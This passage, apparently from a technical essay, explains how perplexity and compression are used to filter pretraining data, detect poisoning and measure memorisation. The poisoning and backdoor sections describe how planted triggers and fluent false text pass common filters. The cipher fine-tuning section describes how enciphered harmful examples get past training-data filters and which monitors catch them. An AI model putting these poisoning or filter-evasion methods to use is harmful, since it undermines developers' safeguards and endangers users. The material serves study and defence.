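*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline that Facebook built for this purpose. It first deletes repeated paragraphs, which make up 70% of the text. To find them, it lowercases each paragraph, replaces digits with a placeholder, removes punctuation and accents, and computes a short fingerprint of what remains. It then drops any paragraph whose fingerprint has already appeared. This removes menus and cookie warnings. Many of those are in English on pages otherwise written in another language, so removing them makes the next step, identifying each page's language, more accurate.

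The program then scores each page by its perplexity under a reference model, which predicts each token from the four before it. Each of 48 languages has its own model, trained on that language's Wikipedia. A low perplexity means that a page reads like Wikipedia. The program sorts each language's pages into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail, from lowest perplexity to highest.

To see whether this order reflected quality, Wenzek and colleagues trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) on each group and tested them on analogies. In English, the vectors trained on the head scored 77.9, those trained on the middle 74.2, and those trained on the tail 62.0. In Polish, the difference between head and tail was only about a third as large. They still did not delete any text based on its score. Besides lists of keywords, the tail contained chatty blog comments and specialist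 forums full of jargon, which they thought some applications might need.

DeepMind filtered the training data for its language model Gopher with simple rules instead of a reference model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on Gopher, describes rules based on statistics such as a page's length and how much of its text is repeated. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) list the limits for repetition. The rules reject a page that exceeds any of these limits.

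| Repetition statistic | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate lines, as a share of lines | 30% |
| Duplicate paragraphs, as a share of paragraphs | 30% |
| Text in duplicate lines, as a share of characters | 20% |
| Text in duplicate paragraphs, as a share of characters | 20% |
| Most frequent sequence of 2, 3 or 4 words | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| All repeated sequences of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11%, 10% |

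Longer word sequences have lower limits because any English page repeats "of the", while a ten-word sequence seldom recurs unless someone copied it. The rules are meant to remove useless pages and to stop models from learning to repeat the same words over and over. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* also tried stricter versions, one of which halves the limits for lines and paragraphs.

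Gopher's rules deal with repetition inside a page. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked for repetition between documents. To find exact copies, they joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text starting there. In the word "banana", this puts "ana" next to "anana". Copies of a passage end up side by side in the sorted list, so a single pass through it finds every repeated passage of 50 tokens or more.

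Exact matching misses pages that come from one template, such as airline advertisements that differ only in the destination. For these, Lee and colleagues took the set of five-token sequences in each document and defined the overlap s of two documents as the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in both together. Comparing every pair would take too long. A method called MinHash compares compact signatures of the documents instead, and it picks out a pair as a possible match with probability

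1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance of flagging two texts as a possible match is about 2% for an overlap of 0.6, 30% for 0.7 and 99.5% for 0.8. A slower comparison then confirms or rejects the match.

The web dataset C4 contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times, even though its makers had already removed duplicates. Exact matching found that 7.2% of C4's tokens, and 19.4% of those in a collection of news articles, belonged to duplicated passages. Models trained on the deduplicated data predicted new text as well as or better than models trained on the original data, with up to 10% lower perplexity, and reproduced less of their training data.

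Two studies show which of these steps open datasets use. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the pipelines of C4, FineWeb, DCLM-baseline and the code dataset StarCoder2. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) ran the filters of Dolma 3.

| Dataset | Repetition rules | Deduplication | Perplexity filter | Learned quality classifier |
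|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None of Gopher's | Yes | No | No |
| FineWeb | Gopher's | Yes | No | No |
| DCLM-baseline | Those of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dolma 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| StarCoder2 | No | Yes | No | No |

All five remove duplicates, but none filters by perplexity. DCLM-baseline and Dolma 3 instead use a small classifier trained to recognise good pages.

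### Which perplexities should a developer keep?

CCNet ranks text with lower perplexity as higher quality, which makes sense when the reference model was trained only on Wikipedia. If the reference model was trained on the same kind of web text that it scores, low perplexity means that the text is easy to predict, so a new model may learn little from it.

*When Less Is More* (Marion et al., 2023) compared perplexity with two methods of choosing pretraining data that need more compute, and found that perplexity worked best. Keeping text with mid-range perplexity gave the best results. Models trained on as little as 30% of the data, selected by perplexity, did better than a model trained on all of it.

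*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner et al., 2024) found that the best perplexity range to keep depends on the corpus. It was again the middle for Dolma, which is mostly web text, but the highest-perplexity half for the Pile, a mixture of more carefully chosen sources. This is likely because the most surprising pages in a web crawl include a lot of junk, while the most surprising documents in a curated collection are often just difficult. The reference model had only 125 million parameters, but training on the data selected with it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average test score by up to 2.04 points. The larger model also matched one trained on unfiltered data in up to 1.45 times fewer steps.

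They also found that a model trained on selected data can do better on tasks yet have higher perplexity on text held out from the original corpus. The held-out text still contains the kinds of pages that the selection removed. A developer who judged a selection by perplexity alone might therefore reject a useful one.

More recent work applies perplexity to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. *PPL-Factory* (2026) uses it to choose examples for language modelling and mathematical reasoning. The method did better than a fixed perplexity rule and better than several methods that need more computation, including ones based on gradients or on the model's attention. *OPUS* (2026) objects that a score computed before training ignores how the model changes. A page that was hard for the model at the start may be easy halfway through. OPUS therefore chooses data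 again at every training step by scoring a small batch of candidates with the current model. Because this scoring has to happen during training, a developer can't score the corpus once and reuse the result.

### Choosing data with a compressor

Gzip can measure how similar two texts are. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

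distance(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If they share many phrases, the joined text might compress to 700 bytes, making the distance (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. If they share almost nothing, the joined text might compress to 890 bytes, making the distance 0.98.

*ZIP-FIT* (Obbad et al., 2024) used this distance to choose fine-tuning data, picking the candidates that were closest on average to examples of the target task. The tasks were writing Python and translating mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. Models trained on this selection reached their lowest loss up to 85.1% faster than models trained on data chosen by competing methods. These tasks suit gzip well because code and formal mathematics repeat the same keywords. Gzip would be much less useful for finding two essays that make the same argument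 in different words.

In *Entropy Law*, Yin and colleagues (2024) instead measured how compressible the selected data is as a whole. They found that models tended to do better after training on data that compresses poorly. (They report the inverse compression ratio, so low values mean varied data.) Their algorithm builds a training set step by step, adding examples that keep the set hard to compress. This discourages redundancy that scoring each example separately would miss. For example, two excellent answers to nearly the same question might both score well, but together they compress easily, so the second adds little.

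The entropy law can only hold among texts that are already sensible, because random bytes are the least compressible data and a model would learn nothing from them. ZIP-FIT selects text that resembles the target, while the entropy law favours examples that don't resemble each other.

### Filtering out poisoned text

An attacker can plant text on the web in the hope that developers will train on it, which is called poisoning. Often the aim is to create a backdoor. Early attacks on text classifiers commonly used a rare or meaningless word as the trigger, inserted into an otherwise normal sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, proposed finding such words with GPT-2. Their method deletes each word in turn and computes

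suspicion(word) = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without the word

If we ignore the effect that each word has on its neighbours, a sentence with nine ordinary words of 5 bits each and a trigger of 17 bits averages 6.2 bits per word, so its perplexity is about 74. Deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity to 32, so the trigger's suspicion score is 42. Deleting an ordinary word instead raises it to 81, for a score of −7. The method removes words whose scores exceed a threshold. Qi and colleagues designed it mainly to clean inputs to a trained classifier, but a developer can also run it on training data.

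Testing single words matters, as windows do in a prompt filter, because a filter that scores a whole text can miss a short trigger. When Zhang and colleagues applied a perplexity filter to whole film reviews, it accepted reviews containing rare-word triggers only 3.4 percentage points less often than the clean originals.

Rare names and typing errors cause false alarms here too, and the method can't find triggers that aren't words. In the same year, Qi and other colleagues published two attacks with such triggers, one using a type of sentence structure and the other a writing style.

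Poison made of plausible falsehoods is even harder to filter. Poison Fountain is a service that lets website owners feed faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. Three annotators working with Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of its documents and found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68%. Yet the text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for pages from FineWeb, so a filter that favoured predictable text would favour the poison. DCLM-baseline's learned classifier also favoured the poison, rating 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages. The code passed StarCoder2's filters 93.6% of the time, almost as often as real code from GitHub (95.0%).

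Perplexity did work against Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages. Nepenthes generates its text with a word-sequence model much like the one behind Shannon's mock English. When that model was trained on old books, only 1.2% of its pages passed the perplexity filter. But when Zhang and colleagues left the HTML tags in place, 68.1% passed, because the tags are very predictable and lower a page's perplexity.

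### Would a filter have stopped the 250 documents?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used perplexity to measure whether an attack had worked. In a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

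To test for the backdoor, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

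Souly and colleagues added the documents directly to the training data and left filtering to future work. A perplexity filter would almost certainly have removed them. The vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a random choice from it has an entropy of 17.6 bits, and no reference model that uses the same tokenizer can average less than that on such text. A typical document has about 125 tokens of ordinary text, at perhaps 4 bits each, and 650 random ones:

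(125 × 4 + 650 × 17.6) / 775 = 15.4 bits

That is a perplexity of about 43,000. The prompt filters described earlier set their thresholds between 1,000 and 2,000.

However, none of the five open datasets has a perplexity filter. Repetition rules wouldn't catch the gibberish, because random tokens seldom repeat a sequence. Deduplication wouldn't catch it either, because every document contains different gibberish. The language identifiers and learned classifiers might well reject a jumble of fragments from many languages, but the study doesn't test this.

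A perplexity filter would have much more trouble catching the study's second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. In the poisoned documents, the 300 tokens after the trigger are a German translation of the original text. A reference model that predicts both languages well would assign low probability to the trigger and the switch, but to little else, and the rest of a 2,048-token document would dilute their effect on its perplexity.

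Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had expected a similar division in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They thought that perplexity filters might catch gibberish, but that most filters would miss false claims in fluent English and documents that teach a model to leak its instructions by repeating the user's prompt. They may have been too pessimistic about the prompt-repeating documents. If such a document stood alone on a page, about half of it would exactly copy the other half, which is far above Gopher's limits for repeated sequences.

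If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter's value depends on how many more it forces the attacker to plant. For an attack that needs 250, a filter that removes 95% of the poison raises the number to 5,000, however large the dataset is. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a false claim posted as a comment on a web page would reach the dataset. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed Dolma 3's filters. The combined chance is 0.13%, so an attacker would need nearly 200,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the dataset. The filters account for much of that difficulty, but they reject ordinary pages almost as often, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed.

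Graf and colleagues also tested a newer practice, in which developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose. Gibberish survived the rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, including any false claims.

### Enciphered fine-tuning data

Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data through an online service. An attacker can use this to teach the model a cipher with harmless examples, then train it on harmful questions and answers written in that cipher. The fine-tuned model refuses a harmful question in English but answers it when it is written in the cipher. A content filter that checks the training data misses the harmful examples because it can't decode them.

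*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduces CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), a benchmark for defences against this attack. It includes both models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, such as general conversation and predicting what proteins do, and models trained on seven ciphers. Some ciphers replace each letter with another symbol. Two others, StartSpeak and EndSpeak, hide each word of the message at the start or end of a line of verse.

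The study used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and tested four monitors. The first was OpenAI's moderation filter, the second was a version of Claude told to watch for ciphers, and the third was the fine-tuned model itself, which judged the text. The fourth was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The table shows the share of harmful enciphered prompts that each monitor caught for five of the ciphers.

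| Cipher | Moderation filter | Claude | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII codes | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Walnut52 (letter substitution)* | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Keyed Polybius square* | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| StartSpeak | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| EndSpeak* | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |

\* The probe's training data did not include this cipher.

CIFR doesn't test perplexity or compression, but their behaviour on the simpler ciphers is fairly easy to predict. Replacing each letter consistently with another leaves every repetition in place, so gzip compresses the enciphered text about as well as the original. Perplexity would rise sharply, as it does for unreadable suffixes. The verse ciphers are harder, because each line is readable English. The hidden words might be somewhat surprising in context, but so are many words in real poems.

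The harmless examples that teach the cipher are as unusual by perplexity as the harmful ones that follow, and a legitimate customer's protein sequences, machine logs or encoded files might be too. CIFR can't show whether a monitor distinguishes harmless cases from harmful ones, because it doesn't define harmless use of a cipher-trained model and includes no harmless enciphered prompts. A monitor that flagged every cipher would get a perfect score in the table. Claude and the fine-tuned model were in fact instructed to reject encrypted messages, and the probe may also have partly learned to recognise ciphers.

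One way to settle such cases is to test the fine-tuned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the training data, works out what attack it might contain and then tries that attack on the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent can detect cipher attacks, but it caught only 50% of all attacks in the study at a 1% false positive rate. Unusual perplexity could help decide which fine-tuning jobs to send to the agent first.

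### What the filters wrongly discard

Filters based on regularity also remove good text with an unusual form. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects through FineWeb's filters, and only 0.3% survived, compared with 1.6% of Poison Fountain's fake documentation. The main cause in both cases was one of Gopher's quality rules, which requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, because documentation is full of numbers, symbols and code fragments. C4, which doesn't have that rule, kept 55.3% of the genuine documentation, although its makers deliberately removed code.

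Some poems would fail the repetition rules. A villanelle has 19 lines and two refrains, each of which appears four times. If the refrains repeat exactly, six of the 19 lines (31.6%) are copies of earlier ones, which is just over Gopher's limit of 30%. Many song lyrics repeat their choruses far more than this.

Small languages pose a different problem because they have less good text for building a reference model. CCNet's English model was trained on 534 million units of Wikipedia text and its Gujarati model on 12 million. Wenzek and colleagues found that the distribution of perplexities varied greatly between languages. They attributed this to the size of each Wikipedia, not the quality of the web pages, so they gave each language its own thresholds. Discarding too much text also does more harm in these languages. Their model trained on Urdu web pages scored 64.3% on a test of reasoning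 about sentences, compared with 57.3% for the one trained on the small Urdu Wikipedia.

Even within English, a perplexity filter may remove more text in some dialects than in others. Gopher's developers reported that it modelled some dialects, such as African American English, less well than others. A filter that used such a model as its reference would tend to give text in those dialects higher perplexity scores and remove more of it. The developers had decided against filtering out toxic text partly because doing so can create new biases against marginalised groups. A perplexity filter could have the same effect even if nobody chose a topic or group to exclude.

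## Can they show what a model has memorised?

Training on a text usually raises the probability that a language model gives it. Outsiders can therefore use a model's probabilities to help work out what it was trained on, which developers seldom publish. An author may want to know whether a model contains her book, a regulator may want to know whether it could repeat someone's phone number, and an evaluator may want to know whether the test questions were in its training data. Perplexity and compression can show that a model has memorised a particular passage, but they are much worse at showing whether an ordinary document was in the training data.

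The ideal measure of how far a model has memorised a text x would be

memorisation(x) = surprisal of x under the same model trained without x − surprisal of x under the model itself

This is a log-likelihood ratio, in bits. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can compute the second term. Computing the first is usually impractical because it would require retraining a large model for every text in question. Researchers' methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

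### Why low perplexity proves little

Perplexity alone doesn't show whether a model has memorised a phrase, because it also depends on how predictable the phrase is. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that any decent model of English assigns lower perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

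In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2 often gave low perplexity to text that was repetitive rather than memorised. They generated 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each, ranked them from lowest perplexity to highest and inspected 100 from near the top of the list. Only nine contained memorised text, mainly material such as software licences, which appear on thousands of web pages. Most of the others were loops such as "I love you. I love you."

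Perplexity has the same weakness in later models. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, looked for stretches of six tokens in which Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, had given each token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of the 4,701 stretches appeared word for word in the training data. The share was 67% for text about drugs, where long names recur, and 25% for nuclear physics. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the search tool and the model used different tokenizers, which could have caused some matches to be missed.

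Memorised outputs can even have higher perplexity than other outputs. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested models that write DNA sequences. None of the lowest-perplexity outputs, one from each of 27 runs, met the study's criterion for extracted training data, and all but one failed a check for repetition or low complexity. The outputs that met the criterion had a higher median perplexity (1.079) than the rest (1.008).

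### Planted secrets

A developer can avoid the problem by planting a secret and comparing it with others she was just as likely to have planted. Carlini, Liu and colleagues call such a secret a canary. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training data. The nine digits were random, so a model that had never seen the sentence would give them a higher probability than another nine only by chance. The developer can therefore compare the canary with the alternatives instead of training another model without it.

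To measure memorisation, they rank all possible secrets from most to least probable under the trained model and compute

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

With a billion possible numbers, the highest exposure is log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. The planted number reached this maximum, with a total surprisal of 14.6 bits. The second-ranked number differed in one digit and had a surprisal of 18.6 bits, making it about 15 times less probable. If the planted number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20 bits. Half of all secrets that were never planted have an exposure of 1 bit or less.

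Exposure can reveal secrets that the model would not normally produce. In this experiment, the model's most probable first digit was 0, so a user who accepted its top suggestion at each step would never have reached the planted number, but someone who could query the probabilities could still have found it.

Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, but a random sample can give an estimate, because exposure equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of candidates at least as probable as the planted one. If one candidate in 1,024 is at least that probable, the exposure is 10. When exposure is very high, a sample may contain no candidate that probable, so Carlini, Liu and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled surprisals and extrapolate.

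"The Secret Sharer" applied the test to Smart Compose, a Google model trained on millions of users' emails to suggest how to finish sentences. The test found no measurable memorisation of canaries that appeared once among a billion sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for the paper's extraction methods to recover it. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary after four insertions. The paper also found that two models with nearly the same accuracy can memorise very different amounts, so a developer can use exposure to choose between training settings.

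Researchers still use the measure, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models because it can detect slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the secret. But the measure can't show whether a model has memorised a particular novel, because nobody has a list of equally likely novels to compare it with.

### Comparing a model with a compressor

For text that nobody planted, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used other predictors as the baseline. One was zlib, a compression library that uses the same method as gzip. It can't have memorised anything, but it handles repetition very well. They ranked GPT-2's output by

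score = average surprisal per token under GPT-2 / size in bits after zlib compression

A low score means that GPT-2 predicts the text easily although zlib can't compress it much.

Take a string that GPT-2 had in fact memorised, the random identifier 1e4bd2a8-e8c8-4a62-adcd-40a936480059, and compare it with "I love you. " written 20 times. Suppose GPT-2 gives both an average surprisal of 0.2 bits per token. Their perplexity is then the same, about 1.15, and can't separate them. Zlib stores the first "I love you. " as 12 characters and the other 19 as a single pointer, so all 240 characters take 22 bytes. The identifier has only 36 characters but contains no repeats worth a pointer, and it takes about 44 bytes. The scores are

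repeated phrase: 0.2 / (22 × 8) = 0.0011

identifier: 0.2 / (44 × 8) = 0.0006

The identifier's score is half as high, so it ranks as more likely to be memorised. All samples in the experiment had the same number of tokens, which would greatly widen the gap between the scores of a loop and a page of random characters.

The other baselines were the perplexities of two smaller versions of GPT-2, which have less room to memorise rare text, and GPT-2's own perplexity on the passage in lower case. Another method used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token window, to catch a memorised passage surrounded by new text. The team generated text in three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with more randomness at the start, and from a few words of web text. The table shows how many of 100 inspected candidates contained memorised text.

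| Ranking method | Empty prompt | More randomness | Web text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Lowest 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |

Altogether they found 604 distinct memorised passages, which they checked with OpenAI against the original training data. Some contained the contact details of private individuals. Zlib gave the most hits in every column, but mostly found fairly common text such as news headlines and licences. It found only one string of random characters, while the comparisons with the smaller models found 10 and 13. This makes sense because zlib isn't trained on English, so it compresses even a famous sentence poorly. A smaller GPT-2 was trained on the famous sentence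 too, so the comparison doesn't flag it.

Repetition in the training data made memorisation much more likely. One training document contained a long list of web links, some of them repeated many times. The largest GPT-2 could reproduce every tested link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none when given the same prompt. This is one reason developers deduplicate their data. Some backdoor scanners rely on a poisoned model having memorised its trigger in the same way.

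The zlib comparison helps less when the candidates are similar. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used it to pick the true ending of a passage from several that a model had generated, and it improved the results only slightly.

### Min-K% and its successor

Membership inference asks a harder question, whether a given text was in the training data at all, even if the model can't recite it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% that needs no second model. They reasoned that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data is less likely to. Their score, expressed in terms of surprisal, is

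Min-K%(x) = average surprisal of the k% of tokens in x that have the highest surprisal

Min-K% Prob averages the bits per token over only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. For example, one ten-token sentence might have 4 bits for every token, while another has eight tokens with 2 bits and two with 12. Both average 4 bits per token, so they have the same perplexity. With k set to 20, the value that Shi and colleagues chose, the first scores 4 and the second 12.

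On their benchmark, WikiMIA, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity and 0.65 for the zlib comparison. They also used it to test whether GPT-3 had been trained on excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in Books3, a collection used to train language models. For nearly 90 of the books, it classified more than half of the excerpts as training data.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text for training data if the text consists of common words. Its successor, Min-K%++, corrects for this by comparing each token's surprisal with what the model expected at that position:

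adjusted score of a token = (entropy of the model's prediction − surprisal of the token) / standard deviation of surprisal under that prediction

It then averages the lowest k% of these adjusted scores, and a high average suggests that the text was in the training data. A token with a surprisal of 10 bits scores only −0.5 if the expected surprisal was 9 bits with a standard deviation of 2, but −4.5 if it was 1 bit with the same standard deviation. The calculation needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which the providers of closed models don't usually reveal.

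The correction doesn't always help. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K%++ did worse than Min-K% on the shortest texts (59.4 against 62.3) and better on the longest (60.2 against 58.2).

### Were the tests measuring the date?

WikiMIA takes its training examples from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its unseen examples from articles about events after the start of 2023. This guarantees that the models weren't trained on the second group, but the two groups also differ in topic and writing style. A detector could separate them using only mentions of recent events.

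Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr tested this with "blind" baselines, which never query the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such baseline, a simple classifier that only counts words, caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's training examples at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack. The attacks' high scores on WikiMIA are therefore not evidence that they detect memorisation.

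Shi and colleagues' study of books has a similar weakness. They set its threshold using 50 older books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. GPT-3 may well have trained on the Books3 titles, but a threshold set this way could also reflect a book's age.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) avoided the gap in dates by using texts that a training set's developers had randomly held back, and found that the attacks often barely beat guessing. However, some held-back texts largely repeat ones in the training data, so it isn't clear what counts as unseen. Removing these makes the remaining texts unusual, and on some versions of the data a word-counting classifier again reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

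Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model during training. They took a copy saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, then used text from before that point as training examples and text from after it as unseen examples. Because the order was random, the two groups differ only in whether the model had been trained on them.

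On this test, the blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as they should. The published attacks (perplexity, the zlib comparison, Min-K% and Min-K%++) scored between 0.489 and 0.513 across five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing. The attacks might still work on some kinds of text, and Wang and colleagues mention code from GitHub as a likely example.

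Researchers still test new methods on the older benchmarks. *Gap-K%* (2026), for instance, uses WikiMIA. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns a text into multiple-choice questions and reports an average AUC of 0.873 across six models. Interpreting such a score also requires knowing how well a blind classifier does on the same texts.

### What stronger tests achieve

These attacks may have failed because the model keeps too little trace of most texts, or because they use a poor substitute for the model trained without the text. To test these explanations, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained models without the text instead of using a substitute. They pretrained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a large pool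 of web text.

For each attack they used 128 of these as reference models, about half of which had been trained on any given text. Their method, the likelihood ratio attack, measures the text's surprisal under the models in each group, then compares which group's results better match its surprisal under the target model. This comes close to the ideal test in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, although it reduces each text to a single number.

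The attack beat guessing, but not by much. For models trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. More passes made the attack more effective. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes.

Successful membership inference didn't mean anyone could extract the text. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as training data for one model. It was right about 713 of them. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the easiest of the 713 to extract, someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

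### Has the model seen the test?

When a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, a model's score may reflect memory instead of ability. Min-K% and perplexity are weak tests for such contamination, for the reasons already given. In a controlled experiment, Shi and colleagues found that contamination is harder to detect when the training set is larger and when the leaked examples appear less often.

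*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses a better comparison, based on the order of the questions. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file is no more likely to assign the lowest surprisal to it than to any other order. An evaluator can therefore compute the surprisal of the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. For an uncontaminated model, the published order has a 1% chance of having the lowest surprisal of the 100. The questions are the same every time, so their date, style and difficulty can't cause a false alarm.

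The test worked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and benchmarks of 1,000 questions, even when the benchmark had appeared only a few times in the training data. However, it detects only models trained on the questions in their published order, so a model trained on shuffled or reworded questions would pass.

Some benchmark creators also put a random identifier in their files, which developers can use to filter the files out of training data. The identifier is in effect a planted secret, so evaluators can check whether a model assigns it an unusually high probability compared with random alternatives.

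### How much can a model hold?

A model's limited storage helps explain why membership inference fails on ordinary documents. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that limit in *How much do language models memorize?* They first had to separate memorisation from generalisation, since a model may predict a text well just because it has learned the language or the subject. In their example, a model that can multiply could predict the 31-digit answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" without having seen it.

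They therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. In theory, this would be the process that generated the data. For real text, they use a model trained on much more data. The measure, which they call unintended memorisation, is

memorised bits = reference model's surprisal − the lower of the two models' surprisals

If a text takes 200 bits to encode using the reference model and 150 bits using the target model, the target has memorised 50 bits of it. If both models can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, the difference for a text that states its value is close to zero. If the reference model predicts the text better than the target does, the formula gives exactly zero.

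To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, at 11 bits each, so it contained 704 bits. As they increased the number of sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 such sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

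The figure is a lower bound on what the parameters could hold, because training may not find the best way to use them. It also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Still, the estimate suggests how little a model could memorise of each document on average. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over the training data, that is 0.002 bits per token, or about 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. A difference of 2 bits would be too small to detect, since two unseen documents of that length can easily differ in surprisal by several hundred bits just because one is harder to read.

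Morris and colleagues' formula for membership inference leads to the same conclusion. They used it to predict how well a test based on surprisal would do on larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and most predictions were within a few points of the result. The formula predicts that the test will do no better than guessing on models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary language models. But this prediction is for the average document. Models don't spread their capacity evenly, and a text that appears thousands of times in the training data may take up far more than its share.

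### The shortest prompt that elicits a text

A different measure asks how little a user has to type to make the model recite something. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text as

ACR = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly

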